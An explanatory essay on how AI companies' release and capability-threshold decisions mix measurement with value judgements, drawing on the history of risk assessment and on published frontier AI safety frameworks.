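# When technical experts present AI release and safety-threshold decisions as technical questions

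## What does it mean to present a release or threshold decision as a technical question?

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. Scientists and engineers design and run these evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and report the scores. The decision to release a model depends on the scores, but also on which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and who would bear it. *Technical framing* means presenting such a decision as one that measurement or engineering alone can settle. A company does this when it announces that "the evaluations show it is safe to deploy", because the evaluations are only part of the basis for that decision.

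The tests leave open a *value judgement*, meaning a judgement about what matters, how much, or for whom, which evidence alone cannot settle. A trial run can confirm or refute the factual claim that a model can break into hospital software. The claim that hospitals should accept a slightly higher chance of attack so that programmers can have a better tool is a value judgement. Evidence about how much the risk rises and how much the tool improves is relevant, but two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether hospitals should accept the risk.

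### What a company decides before a release

In a *release decision*, a company decides whether to make a model available, and if so when, to whom and with what safeguards. Companies often make this decision in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three. The company first trains and tests a model inside isolated computer systems (research), then lets employees use it for practical work (internal deployment), and finally makes it available to people and organisations outside the company (external deployment). A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage.

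The choices therefore begin well before launch, with whether to train the model further. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. A company also chooses who gets access. Anthropic at first gave its model Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had the same help, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos*. A company can also publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Anyone can then copy the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. If the company keeps the weights private, it can add filters that block dangerous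 requests, or monitor how customers use the model. The same test results are compatible with many combinations of these choices.

Most leading developers have published a *safety framework*, a policy that links levels of dangerous ability to tests, safeguards and decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one. Anthropic (2026) calls its framework voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and explain the thresholds they use, but the passage METR quotes lets developers define those thresholds themselves.

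A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a company says it must add safeguards or halt. Nine of METR's twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before it is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the general form: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. An actual risk threshold, from United States aviation, is that the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

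AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, since a model's ability is easier to test than the chance that somebody will use it to do damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capabilities are only an indirect proxy for risk. A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be released. The Forum's later *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) separates the threshold that marks a dangerous ability from the one that determines whether a model with that ability may be released once safeguards are in place.

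### An invented example: 30 out of 100

Suppose a company is worried about how well its next model can hack. Its engineers give the model 100 test programs with known security flaws, and it exploits the flaws in 30. The company's cut-off is 50, so it announces that the model "is below the threshold" and releases it.

The only thing anyone measured is that the model exploited 30 of the 100 programs. Other engineers can rerun the test to see whether they get the same figure, and they can use statistics to estimate how far to trust it. If the 100 programs are a random sample of a larger family of programs, the model's success rate across that family is probably between about 22% and 40% (a conventional 95% interval), well under half. Even this result takes some interpretation. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people often present a test score as a direct measurement of capability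 when it is an inference that rests on assumptions about what being capable at the task means. Perhaps the model had one attempt at each program and would have exploited 55 with ten. For reasons like this, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

The company chose everything else, starting with the test. If the 100 programs are web servers and office software, with no hospital equipment or water plant controls, a model that is poor at attacking offices but very good at attacking hospitals would get a reassuring score. Anthropic makes a related admission in a November 2026 research post, which Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The post says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it did better on "a set of evals someone built". *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks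 Benchmark Safety?* (2026) goes further and classes safety tests as normative rather than descriptive, because they assess a model's potential to cause harm, while ordinary tests assess how well it performs. That is a slight overstatement, since the count of 30 is as descriptive as any other count, but the decision that these 100 programs are the ones to worry about is normative.

The company also chose the cut-off of 50. Suppose it fears a cyberattack causing $1 billion of damage. Its analysts put the chance of such an attack in any year at 4% without the new model, and they estimate that releasing a model with a score of 50 would raise it to 5%. The managers decide that one extra percentage point is the most they will accept, so they set the cut-off at 50.

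That figure combines a claim about the world with a value judgement. The claim is that a score of 50 corresponds to one extra percentage point, which no feasible experiment could check (the physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-science"). The value judgement is to set the limit at one percentage point. This means accepting an expected loss of up to $10 million a year (1% of $1 billion), which would fall on the victims of the attack, who may never have used the model or earned anything from it.

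Suppose that a hospital administrator sets the limit at half a percentage point instead and, for simplicity, that the added chance grows in proportion to the score. The cut-off then falls to 25. The model that scored 30 adds 0.6 of a percentage point, which is under the managers' limit but over the administrator's, even though its score and the analysts' estimate are the same in both cases.

A real company may never have gone through these steps. It may have picked 50 because it was a round number, or because the previous model scored 20 and 50 seemed far off. The cut-off still implies some level of accepted risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that each capability threshold in one developer's policy functions as an implicit risk tolerance, and that the company will operate with a tolerance whether or not it states one.

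In the invented company, engineers picked the programs, analysts supplied the estimate, managers set the limit, and nobody outside the company had a say. This is close to present practice, since Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the companies that build the models still do much of the safety testing internally. By contrast, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents rather than leaving it to each manufacturer.

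The statement "The model is below the threshold" is true, but using it to answer "Should the company release the model?" is a problem. A listener who accepts that answer has to assume that the threshold is in the right place and that a score below it is enough to justify release. The statement gives no reason to assume either.

### Expert evidence, expert decisions and technical framing

Technical framing is easily confused with two other things, and pointing it out is not a complaint about experts.

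*Using expert evidence* means asking people with specialised knowledge what they have found. The invented company's board does this when it asks the engineers for the score and the analysts for the estimate. The board could hardly decide sensibly without this evidence, and it can still decide that 0.6 of a percentage point is too much.

*Leaving a decision to experts* means giving them the authority to choose. The board might tell its safety team to decide on the release, and the team might report, "We judged that 0.6 of a percentage point was acceptable given the good that the model will do." In that case, the experts made the value judgement and said so. Whether they should have that authority is a separate question.

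*Technical framing* means describing the value choice in a decision as a finding. The person doing so need not be an expert. Suppose a chief executive with no scientific training overrules the safety team, releases the model and tells reporters that "the evaluations show it is safe". The executive has taken the decision away from the experts and also framed it as technical. Executives often do hold formal authority at AI companies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group makes "expert recommendations" about safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result.

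Risk management standards, as Ziosi and colleagues set them out, separate risk analysis (working out how likely and how severe a harm is) from risk evaluation (comparing the result with criteria for what is acceptable). *Public safety*, Harold L. Davis's editorial in Physics Today, drew the same distinction in 1976, saying that scientists and engineers "can only measure or estimate risk" and that the public or its representatives must decide whether the risk is acceptable. On that view, "safe" means "of acceptable risk", so a claim that tests have shown a product to be safe includes a value judgement.

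Mayo (1985), a philosopher of statistics, gives an example from medicine. In 1966 a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration on the contraceptive pill reported that it had found "no adequate scientific data, at this time, proving these compounds unsafe for human use". Even if this was accurate, it treated the pill as acceptable until someone proved it unsafe, and that choice about the burden of proof does not follow from the data. A follow-up report in 1969 explicitly weighed the benefits against the risks.

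Technical framing does not require bad faith, and nothing in the 1966 wording suggests any. An engineer who joins the invented company after someone else has set the cut-off at 50 will treat that number as one more specification, like the memory limit on a server. After a year of testing models against it, the engineer may come to feel that "below the threshold" and "safe" mean the same thing, and will then be sincere in saying that the tests show the model to be safe. Calling that statement technical framing describes the statement, not the speaker's motives, which the words alone seldom reveal.

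### How the wording differs

The statements in this table are invented, and all of them concern the same imaginary company.

| The choice presented as a finding | The choice stated openly |
|---|---|
| "The evaluations show it is safe to deploy." | "The model exploited 30 of 100 test programs. We think the remaining risk is worth taking for the benefits we expect, and here is why." |
| "The model is below the threshold." | "The model scored 30 and our limit is 50. We set it there because we will accept up to one extra percentage point in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack." |
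| "Our testing found no need for further safeguards." | "A stricter filter would cut the risk by about a third. It would also block a good deal of legitimate security work, and we decided against it." |

The open versions are longer and easier to criticize. A reader can reply that one percentage point is too much, or that the people at risk were never asked. The only obvious reply to "the evaluations show it is safe" is to dispute the evaluations, which takes expertise, and often access, that most people lack. Stating a choice openly does not make it a good one, since a company could be candid about setting a reckless limit.

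Real documents tend to mix the two registers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "science-backed evaluations" that inform whether a model's risks "remain within acceptable levels", which seems to treat the acceptable levels as given. The same section then describes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This acknowledges that judgement is involved in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, but doesn't address where the threshold should be. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also mixed the registers when the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CBS News's *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as if reporting a measurement, and also that "there's a trade off" between keeping a model within its instructions and having it persist when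 a task gets difficult.

*Managing frontier AI risk* presents a rule against training frontier models with live internet access as the company's own judgement, introducing it with the words "we believe the responsible approach is". According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic has said of one of its limits that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

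Sometimes companies leave out even the factual half of the argument. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, complains that companies publish test results that often look strong, conclude from them that the model's abilities are not too dangerous, and usually do not explain why the results support that conclusion. In the invented example, the company would report the 30 and call the model "safe" without mentioning the 50.

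### When the framing is accurate

Many questions within a release decision are purely technical, and it is correct to present them that way because they can't be answered by appealing to values. For example, does the score of 30 hold up when another team reruns the test? Had the model already seen the 100 programs during training? Does the filter stop the requests that the company says it stops?

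A rule fixed in advance can turn a larger question into a technical one. If the invented company published its cut-off of 50 last year, along with its reasons, then engineers can settle whether this year's model falls below it, and they are right to report "below the threshold" if it does. An aircraft manufacturer is in the same position when it shows that a part meets the regulator's failure limit. The rule still rests on a value judgement, but someone made that judgement earlier, and anyone who wants to contest it knows where to find it.

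Sometimes the decision involves a judgement, but it hardly matters. If the model had exploited none of the 100 programs, even with many attempts and expert help, the managers and the hospital administrator would both have approved its release as far as hacking was concerned. Calling that result a technical finding leaves out a judgement that neither of them would dispute.

A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether two people who accept all the same measurements and estimates could still reasonably disagree about the release. They probably could not if the score were zero, but they could if it were 30. In that second case, the managers and the administrator agree that the model adds 0.6 of a percentage point, and another thousand test programs would not bring them closer to agreeing about the release.

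## Which parts of a safety threshold can science settle?

The managers and the hospital administrator in the invented example disagreed about a limit, but both accepted on trust the analysts' estimate of the added risk, which no feasible experiment could check. A safety threshold can therefore depend on factual claims that the evidence cannot settle, as well as on value judgments. Scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how to tell the two apart, mostly in debates about drugs, radiation and chemicals.

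### Questions of fact that science cannot answer

The obvious way to divide the work is for scientists to supply the means and politicians to choose the ends. Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* illustrated this model in 1972 with the supersonic transport, an airliner Americans were then arguing about. The scientist says whether its flights will cause more skin cancer, and the politician decides whether the country should build it.

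Weinberg thought this too simple even where the science is clear, because ends and means are hard to separate. An end such as faster travel has side effects that scientists have to trace and somebody then has to judge morally. Means also have consequences outside engineering, so an engineer who recommends a longer runway as a technical fix is also recommending that somebody's land be taken.

Weinberg's main subject, though, was a kind of question that the simple model leaves out. Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions which "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". They are questions of fact, stated in scientific language, and they look as if research could answer them.

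One of them concerns radiation and mutations in mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, about one two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by half a per cent. That dose mattered because standard-setting bodies had accepted a similar one, about 170 millirems a year, for members of the public. Weinberg reported that detecting this rise with 95% confidence would require about 8 billion mice. Even at 60% confidence, a very lax standard, it would require 195 million.

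The numbers are so large because mutations vary by chance from one group of mice to the next, and this variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of animals. Detecting an effect half as big therefore takes four times as many mice. If researchers raise the dose about thirtyfold, to roughly what a woman might receive over her child-bearing years, the number of mice should fall by a factor of about 900, to some 9 million, which is close to Weinberg's own figure of about 10 million. Even with that many mice, researchers would have to assume that a dose given all at once acts like the same dose spread over decades, and that people respond as mice do.

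No experiment of any size can prove that something is completely harmless. If a test harms none of 1,000 animals, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because the usual 95% upper limit when no harm is observed is roughly three divided by the number of animals tested.

Very rare accidents raise a similar difficulty. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear reactor, engineers draw an accident tree of the component failures that could combine to cause one. They then calculate the probability from the known failure rates of the parts. Weinberg gave one in ten million per reactor per year as the sort of figure this method produces. He distrusted it, partly because it was so small and partly because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way a reactor might fail.

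Checking the engineers' estimate directly would mean something like running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even that would not be enough. If the estimate is right, those ten million reactor-years would produce one accident on average, but there is a 37% chance that they would produce none. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one accident per ten million reactor-years, the engineers would need about 30 million reactor-years without an accident.

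A single safety argument can contain both questions that science can settle and questions that it can't. Experts agreed that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the operators had further defences. Everyone who had studied the matter also thought it extremely unlikely that all the rods would fail at once, but some called it incredible and others would not, and there was no experiment they could do to settle the disagreement.

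Weinberg distinguished three ways a question can go beyond science. Answering it may be impractically expensive, as with the mice and the reactors. The subject matter may be too variable, as in much of social science, because public policy often depends on what particular people will do. During the Cuban crisis, for example, President Kennedy had to guess how Premier Khrushchev would behave. Or the question may be about what is valuable rather than what is true, such as which fields of research deserve money.

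That last group doesn't fit Weinberg's own definition, since he defined trans-scientific questions as questions of fact. Using the same label for questions of fact and questions of value is unhelpful because they need different remedies. More money and time would help with the mouse experiment, at least in principle, but they wouldn't settle how much a government should care about astronomy. The invented company's estimate is trans-scientific in both of the factual senses, because billion-dollar attacks are rare and depend on what a few criminals decide to do.

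### Unanswerable, or only unanswered?

The physicist Harvey Brooks raised a related objection in a letter to *Minerva*, the journal that had published the essay. In the letter, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, Brooks called the distinction useful but complained that Weinberg had mixed questions that the methods of science inherently cannot answer with questions that are unanswerable only because of the present state of knowledge.

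Brooks was right about this. A company or agency that calls a question "beyond science" may be excusing itself from research it could do. The opposite mistake is to promise that further research will settle a question that depends on values, which delays the choice indefinitely.

Weinberg later conceded, in *Science and Its Limits*, an essay in the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986), that the boundary of what science can settle is fuzzy and may recede towards rarer events as science advances. He also thought that facts and values mix most near this boundary. A scientist who regards nuclear power as evil because it spreads nuclear weapons will probably read ambiguous leukaemia data from Nagasaki differently from one who has spent a career making reactors work, although the two will agree about the lifetime of a subatomic particle.

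Regulators often can't wait for science to settle a question, because the law requires them to set a limit on, say, low-level radiation whether or not anyone knows what it does. Weinberg called this the regulator's dilemma. He advised regulators to base the rule on the uncertainty where scientists can put bounds on it, and otherwise to change the rule so that it doesn't depend on an unanswerable question. Engineering sometimes makes such a change possible. In Weinberg's account, the dispute over the permitted dose near nuclear plants eased once manufacturers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the original limit.

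In the 1972 essay Weinberg also sorted the questions behind one decision, whether to build an airliner whose exhaust might affect the ozone layer. He thought scientists had already settled whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. He considered the exhaust's effect on the ozone layer partly a matter of opinion, so he suggested formal hearings in which each side could question the other's experts. He saw whether to build the airliner as a political question. The scientist's special duty, he wrote, was "to make clear where science ends and trans-science begins".

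He admitted that experts find this hard. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin argued bitterly with most nuclear scientists about low-level radiation, and neither side was quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved.

### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers had already given a reason to doubt that the questions Weinberg classed as scientific are free of values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter even into research that goes perfectly well.

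Rudner argued that part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Because no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. Rudner compared two factory tests. People should demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

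Rudner thought the point was general, and he was especially curious about the Manhattan Project. He asked how sure its scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had considered that sure enough. He also wondered whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

*Inductive risk* is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel. In Hempel's view, values are not evidence for a hypothesis. Wanting a drug to be safe, for example, doesn't show that it is. Values matter only in deciding how much evidence to require, because that decision involves weighing the consequences of wrongly accepting the hypothesis against those of wrongly rejecting it.

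In statistics, researchers make this choice when they set a significance level. At the common 5% level, they will report an effect in about one in twenty of the tests where there is none (a false positive). Tightening the level to 1% in the same experiment produces fewer false positives, but researchers will miss more real effects (false negatives). In a test of a suspected poison, false positives tend to burden industry with needless rules, and false negatives tend to leave the public exposed. A larger study would reduce both errors, but Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study with just 200 rats.

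Douglas showed that such choices also arise long before anyone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Her main case is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Regulators relied heavily on its slides of female rat livers, which pathologists have examined at least three times. At the middle of the three doses, they found tumours in 20 of the 50 rats in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990.

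The 1990 count came from seven pathologists whom a contractor had assembled at the paper industry's request. They disagreed about many of the slides, so they voted and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the recount. Pathologists had adopted a new classification of liver abnormalities since the earlier count, so values don't explain the whole difference between the two. But a pathologist still has to decide how to classify a borderline slide, and one who calls every doubtful case harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous.

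The usual safeguard is to hide each rat's dose from the pathologists. It could not fully work here because the two higher doses caused liver damage that was visible on the slides. Those doses also had the most borderline cases.

### Working out the cut-off

We can calculate how much risk is too much from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. A standard rule for acting under uncertainty is to choose the action with the best expected result, found by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, explains the rule with a frozen lake. A skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, which is an 80% probability that it will hold. If an afternoon's skating is exactly as good as a soaking is bad, the expected value of skating is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. That is better than the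 zero from staying on the bank, so the skater should try the ice. If a soaking were ten times as bad, the expected value would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and the skater should stay off.

Now replace the ice with a product that may be dangerous. Call the probability that it is dangerous *p*. There are two ways to go wrong:

- releasing the product when it is dangerous, at a cost of L_r
- withholding the product when it is safe, at a cost of L_w

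Count a correct decision as costing nothing. Releasing the product then has an expected cost of p × L_r, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L_w. Withholding is the better choice when

p × L_r > (1 − p) × L_w

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

p > L_w / (L_w + L_r)

The right-hand side is the cut-off. It depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either. If a wrongful release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful withholding, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If it is 4 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

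Suppose the evidence puts the probability of danger at 10%, and count the cost of wrongly withholding the product as 1.

| A wrongful release is | Cut-off | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as bad | 20% | 0.4 | 0.9 | Release |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | Either |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 9.9 | 0.9 | Withhold |

Two people who accept the same 10% can therefore reach opposite decisions if they weigh the two errors differently.

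Further research might still end their disagreement. If new tests put the probability below 1%, both would release the product, and if the tests put it above 20%, both would withhold it. If the probability is between those figures, they will still disagree, however precisely scientists measure it. So it is worth asking, before paying for more tests, whether the results could plausibly fall outside that range.

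Using the formula involves further choices. The people who would be harmed by a dangerous product are often not the people who would benefit from a safe one, and comparing L_r with L_w assumes that a benefit to one group can make up for a loss to the other. The losses included also depend on who lists them. A manufacturer may count lost sales under L_w, while a patient waiting for a new drug would count the months of illness.

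The expected-cost rule is open to dispute. Jeffrey discussed an alternative, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, under which people choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In a plain choice between releasing and withholding, *p* does not affect the minimax decision. Anyone following the rule who thinks a wrongful release is worse than a wrongful withholding would have to withhold the product whether *p* was 10% or one in a million. Jeffrey thought that following minimax everywhere would be extremely pessimistic, but he accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise and regretted that nobody had worked out when.

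The formula also needs a value for *p*, which for the most serious dangers is often the kind of quantity Weinberg thought science could not supply. If experts can say only that the probability is between 0.1% and 30%, neither a 1% nor a 20% cut-off produces a decision.

### Can scientists just report the probability?

The algebra suggests a way to avoid Rudner's conclusion. Jeffrey proposed that scientists supply *p* and let whoever has to decide judge how bad each error would be. He granted that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses.

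He had a good argument for it. A laboratory might test a batch of polio vaccine for live virus on behalf of two customers, a doctor who wants to inoculate children and a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. The doctor should insist on more certainty than the vet. If the laboratory declares the batch free of live virus, it has applied the same standard of proof for both customers, and that standard must be wrong for at least one of them. If it always uses the strictest standard, the vet has to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If it reports a probability instead, each customer can apply their own cut-off.

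Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so must decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also noted that there was no satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that scientific practice is quite different from his account. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them a probability.

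Rudner's answer seems a bit too quick. A scientist who is unsure of the 10% can report a range, and say how uncertain that range is, without declaring the matter closed. Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but tries to repair it in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. The paper starts from the form in which advisers have to communicate their results, and from the difference between private and public decisions. The form could matter because an adviser who has to rate a danger "low", "medium" or "high" must decide which rating fits a 10% chance, and a minister may act on the rating without seeing the number.

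Douglas has a stronger reply, because it concerns how scientists arrive at *p*. Whoever reported a cancer risk from the dioxin study had to use one of the tumour counts, and each count rested on dozens of decisions about doubtful slides. The probability a regulator receives already reflects those decisions, and the regulator can't reweigh them, so if the scientists didn't think about the consequences of error, nobody did. Douglas adds that people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative. A scientist who can foresee the harm a mistaken statement would do has some responsibility for it, as anyone else would.

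A weaker form of Jeffrey's division of labour is still possible. Scientists could report how the answer changes with each contestable choice, for example by giving a regulator the risk under each of the three tumour counts. This is practical with three counts, but much harder when a study contains hundreds of small judgements, most of which the researchers made without noticing.

Douglas allows that values matter less in some cases than in others. When scientists have almost no doubt about a result, they have little need to weigh the consequences of being wrong. Mistakes in some research, such as work on the coherence of atom beams, also seem unlikely to hurt anyone outside the field.

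### The 1983 line between assessment and management

Government agencies had to make decisions while philosophers still disagreed. By the early 1980s American regulators were struggling to defend theirs on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation and asbestos, and Congress provided for a study of how they assessed such risks. The study produced the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), and agencies soon adopted its vocabulary for the problem.

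The Council's committee distinguished *risk assessment* from *risk management*. In the four steps of assessment, scientists identify the hazard (can this chemical cause cancer?), estimate how the effect varies with the dose, estimate people's exposure, and combine the results into a description of the risk. In management, officials compare the possible responses and choose one, considering the risk as well as economics, engineering and politics. According to the National Academies text, this choice "necessarily requires the use of value judgments", for instance about whether a risk is acceptable and whether the cost of reducing it is reasonable.

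The committee distinguished between the two kinds of work but did not propose separate organisations for them. It recommended no radical reorganisation because it thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising would not fix.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) endorsed the distinction in 1984. It had a pressing reason to do so, because many people had come to believe that it was distorting science for political ends, and William Ruckelshaus had just returned as its head to restore confidence. He said in 1983 that risk assessment "must be based on scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", as quoted in Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991).

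Critics reply that no assessor can meet that standard, because the evidence doesn't cover every step of an assessment. For example, the doses in a rat study are far larger than those people encounter, so an assessor has to assume something about the shape of the dose-response curve in between. A default is an assumption of this kind that an agency uses unless it has good evidence against it.

A hypothetical case shows how much a default can matter. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in an extra 10% of rats at a dose of 100 units, and a group of 50 rats given 10 units shows no detectable increase. One assessor assumes that the extra risk is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. Each unit then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, so a limit of one extra cancer per million allows a dose of 0.001 units. Another assessor assumes that the chemical has no effect below some threshold dose,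 treats 10 units as harmless, and divides by 100 as a safety margin. This allows 0.1 units, a hundred times as much.

The rat experiment cannot show which assessor is right. The straight line predicts cancer in an extra 1% of rats at 10 units, which averages half a rat in a group of 50 and is too small to detect. Actual limits for dioxin differed by about as much as the assessors' limits. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

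The one-in-a-million limit is openly a policy choice, made in risk management. The choice between a straight line and a threshold affects the final number just as much, but it is made during the risk assessment, so it looks like a scientific finding. Douglas's dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, concluded that risk assessment "cannot be claimed to be value-free". The legal scholar Wendy Wagner coined the phrase "science charade" to describe agencies exaggerating science's role in choices like this one.

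Members of the 1983 committee knew that assessment involves judgement. Warner North, who had served on it, later wrote that because knowledge is incomplete, assessors have to make "choices among sets of scientifically plausible options". North (1993), in *Relationship of Workshop to NRC's 1983 Red Book Report*, still valued assessment as a consistent way of summarising science for regulators. The critics' argument refutes the claim that everything on the assessment side is pure science, but it does not show that the distinction is useless. An official who decides that one cancer in a million is acceptable is doing something different from a toxicologist counting tumours, even if the toxicologist's work also involves judgement.

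The committee's remedy was to choose the defaults in advance and write them down. It proposed a permanent board on risk assessment methods, and a later National Academies review lists "establishing inference guidelines" among the board's intended tasks. Written guidelines would stop assessors from picking whichever curve suited the case and would give outsiders something definite to challenge. They would also let whoever wrote them choose between the straight line and the threshold, and the committee wanted the board under the auspices of the National Academy of Sciences.

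## Where are the value judgements in an AI company's capability thresholds?

The 1983 committee wanted assessors to write down their assumptions in advance, so that outsiders would have something definite to challenge. AI companies do this in safety frameworks that each writes for itself. Sixteen of them signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company decides for itself how much risk is intolerable, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

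Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026, five months after a complete rewrite. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, but announced in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further. OpenAI also has the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A capability threshold in any of these documents may be only a sentence long, but the company made a series of decisions to arrive at it, and measurement could inform only some of them.

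### Which harms to track

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work, but it has no separate threshold for hacking. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 account of its models' risks, Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats. Mowshowitz understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic takes hacking seriously enough to have held back Claude Mythos for fear of what attackers could do with it, so the disagreement is mostly about how much harm counts as catastrophic.

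OpenAI puts an ability on its list if the danger meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, the harm must be severe, tests must be able to measure the ability, existing tools must not already make the harm possible, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Evidence can show whether a particular danger meets a criterion, but the criteria are choices about what to leave out. The last criterion excludes damage that builds up over years and that people could in principle undo.

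The measurement criterion excludes dangers for which nobody has a good test. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. One practical argument for this rule is that a threshold nobody can test would never trigger anything. But how easily a company can measure a danger is a poor guide to how much people should worry about it.

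### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe and do. At the highest level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI said that the framework covers only severe harms as the company defines them, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of these problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would continue to handle them in other ways, such as banning the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigating misuse, and supporting laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

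The point about the definition is probably right, but OpenAI wrote the definition, which counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A campaign that swung an election by deceiving voters might kill nobody and do damage that has no agreed dollar value, so it would be hard to count as severe. Choosing to measure harm in deaths and dollars is a value judgement, and better measurements of how persuasive models are would not show whether that choice was right.

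The point about societal solutions is partly factual and has some merit, since testing one model before release can hardly show how millions of conversations would affect an election. But the same point applies to dangers that OpenAI kept on its list. Its plans for the most dangerous biological abilities include contributing to pandemic preparedness, which is also a societal solution. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that persuasion calls for a societal response but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

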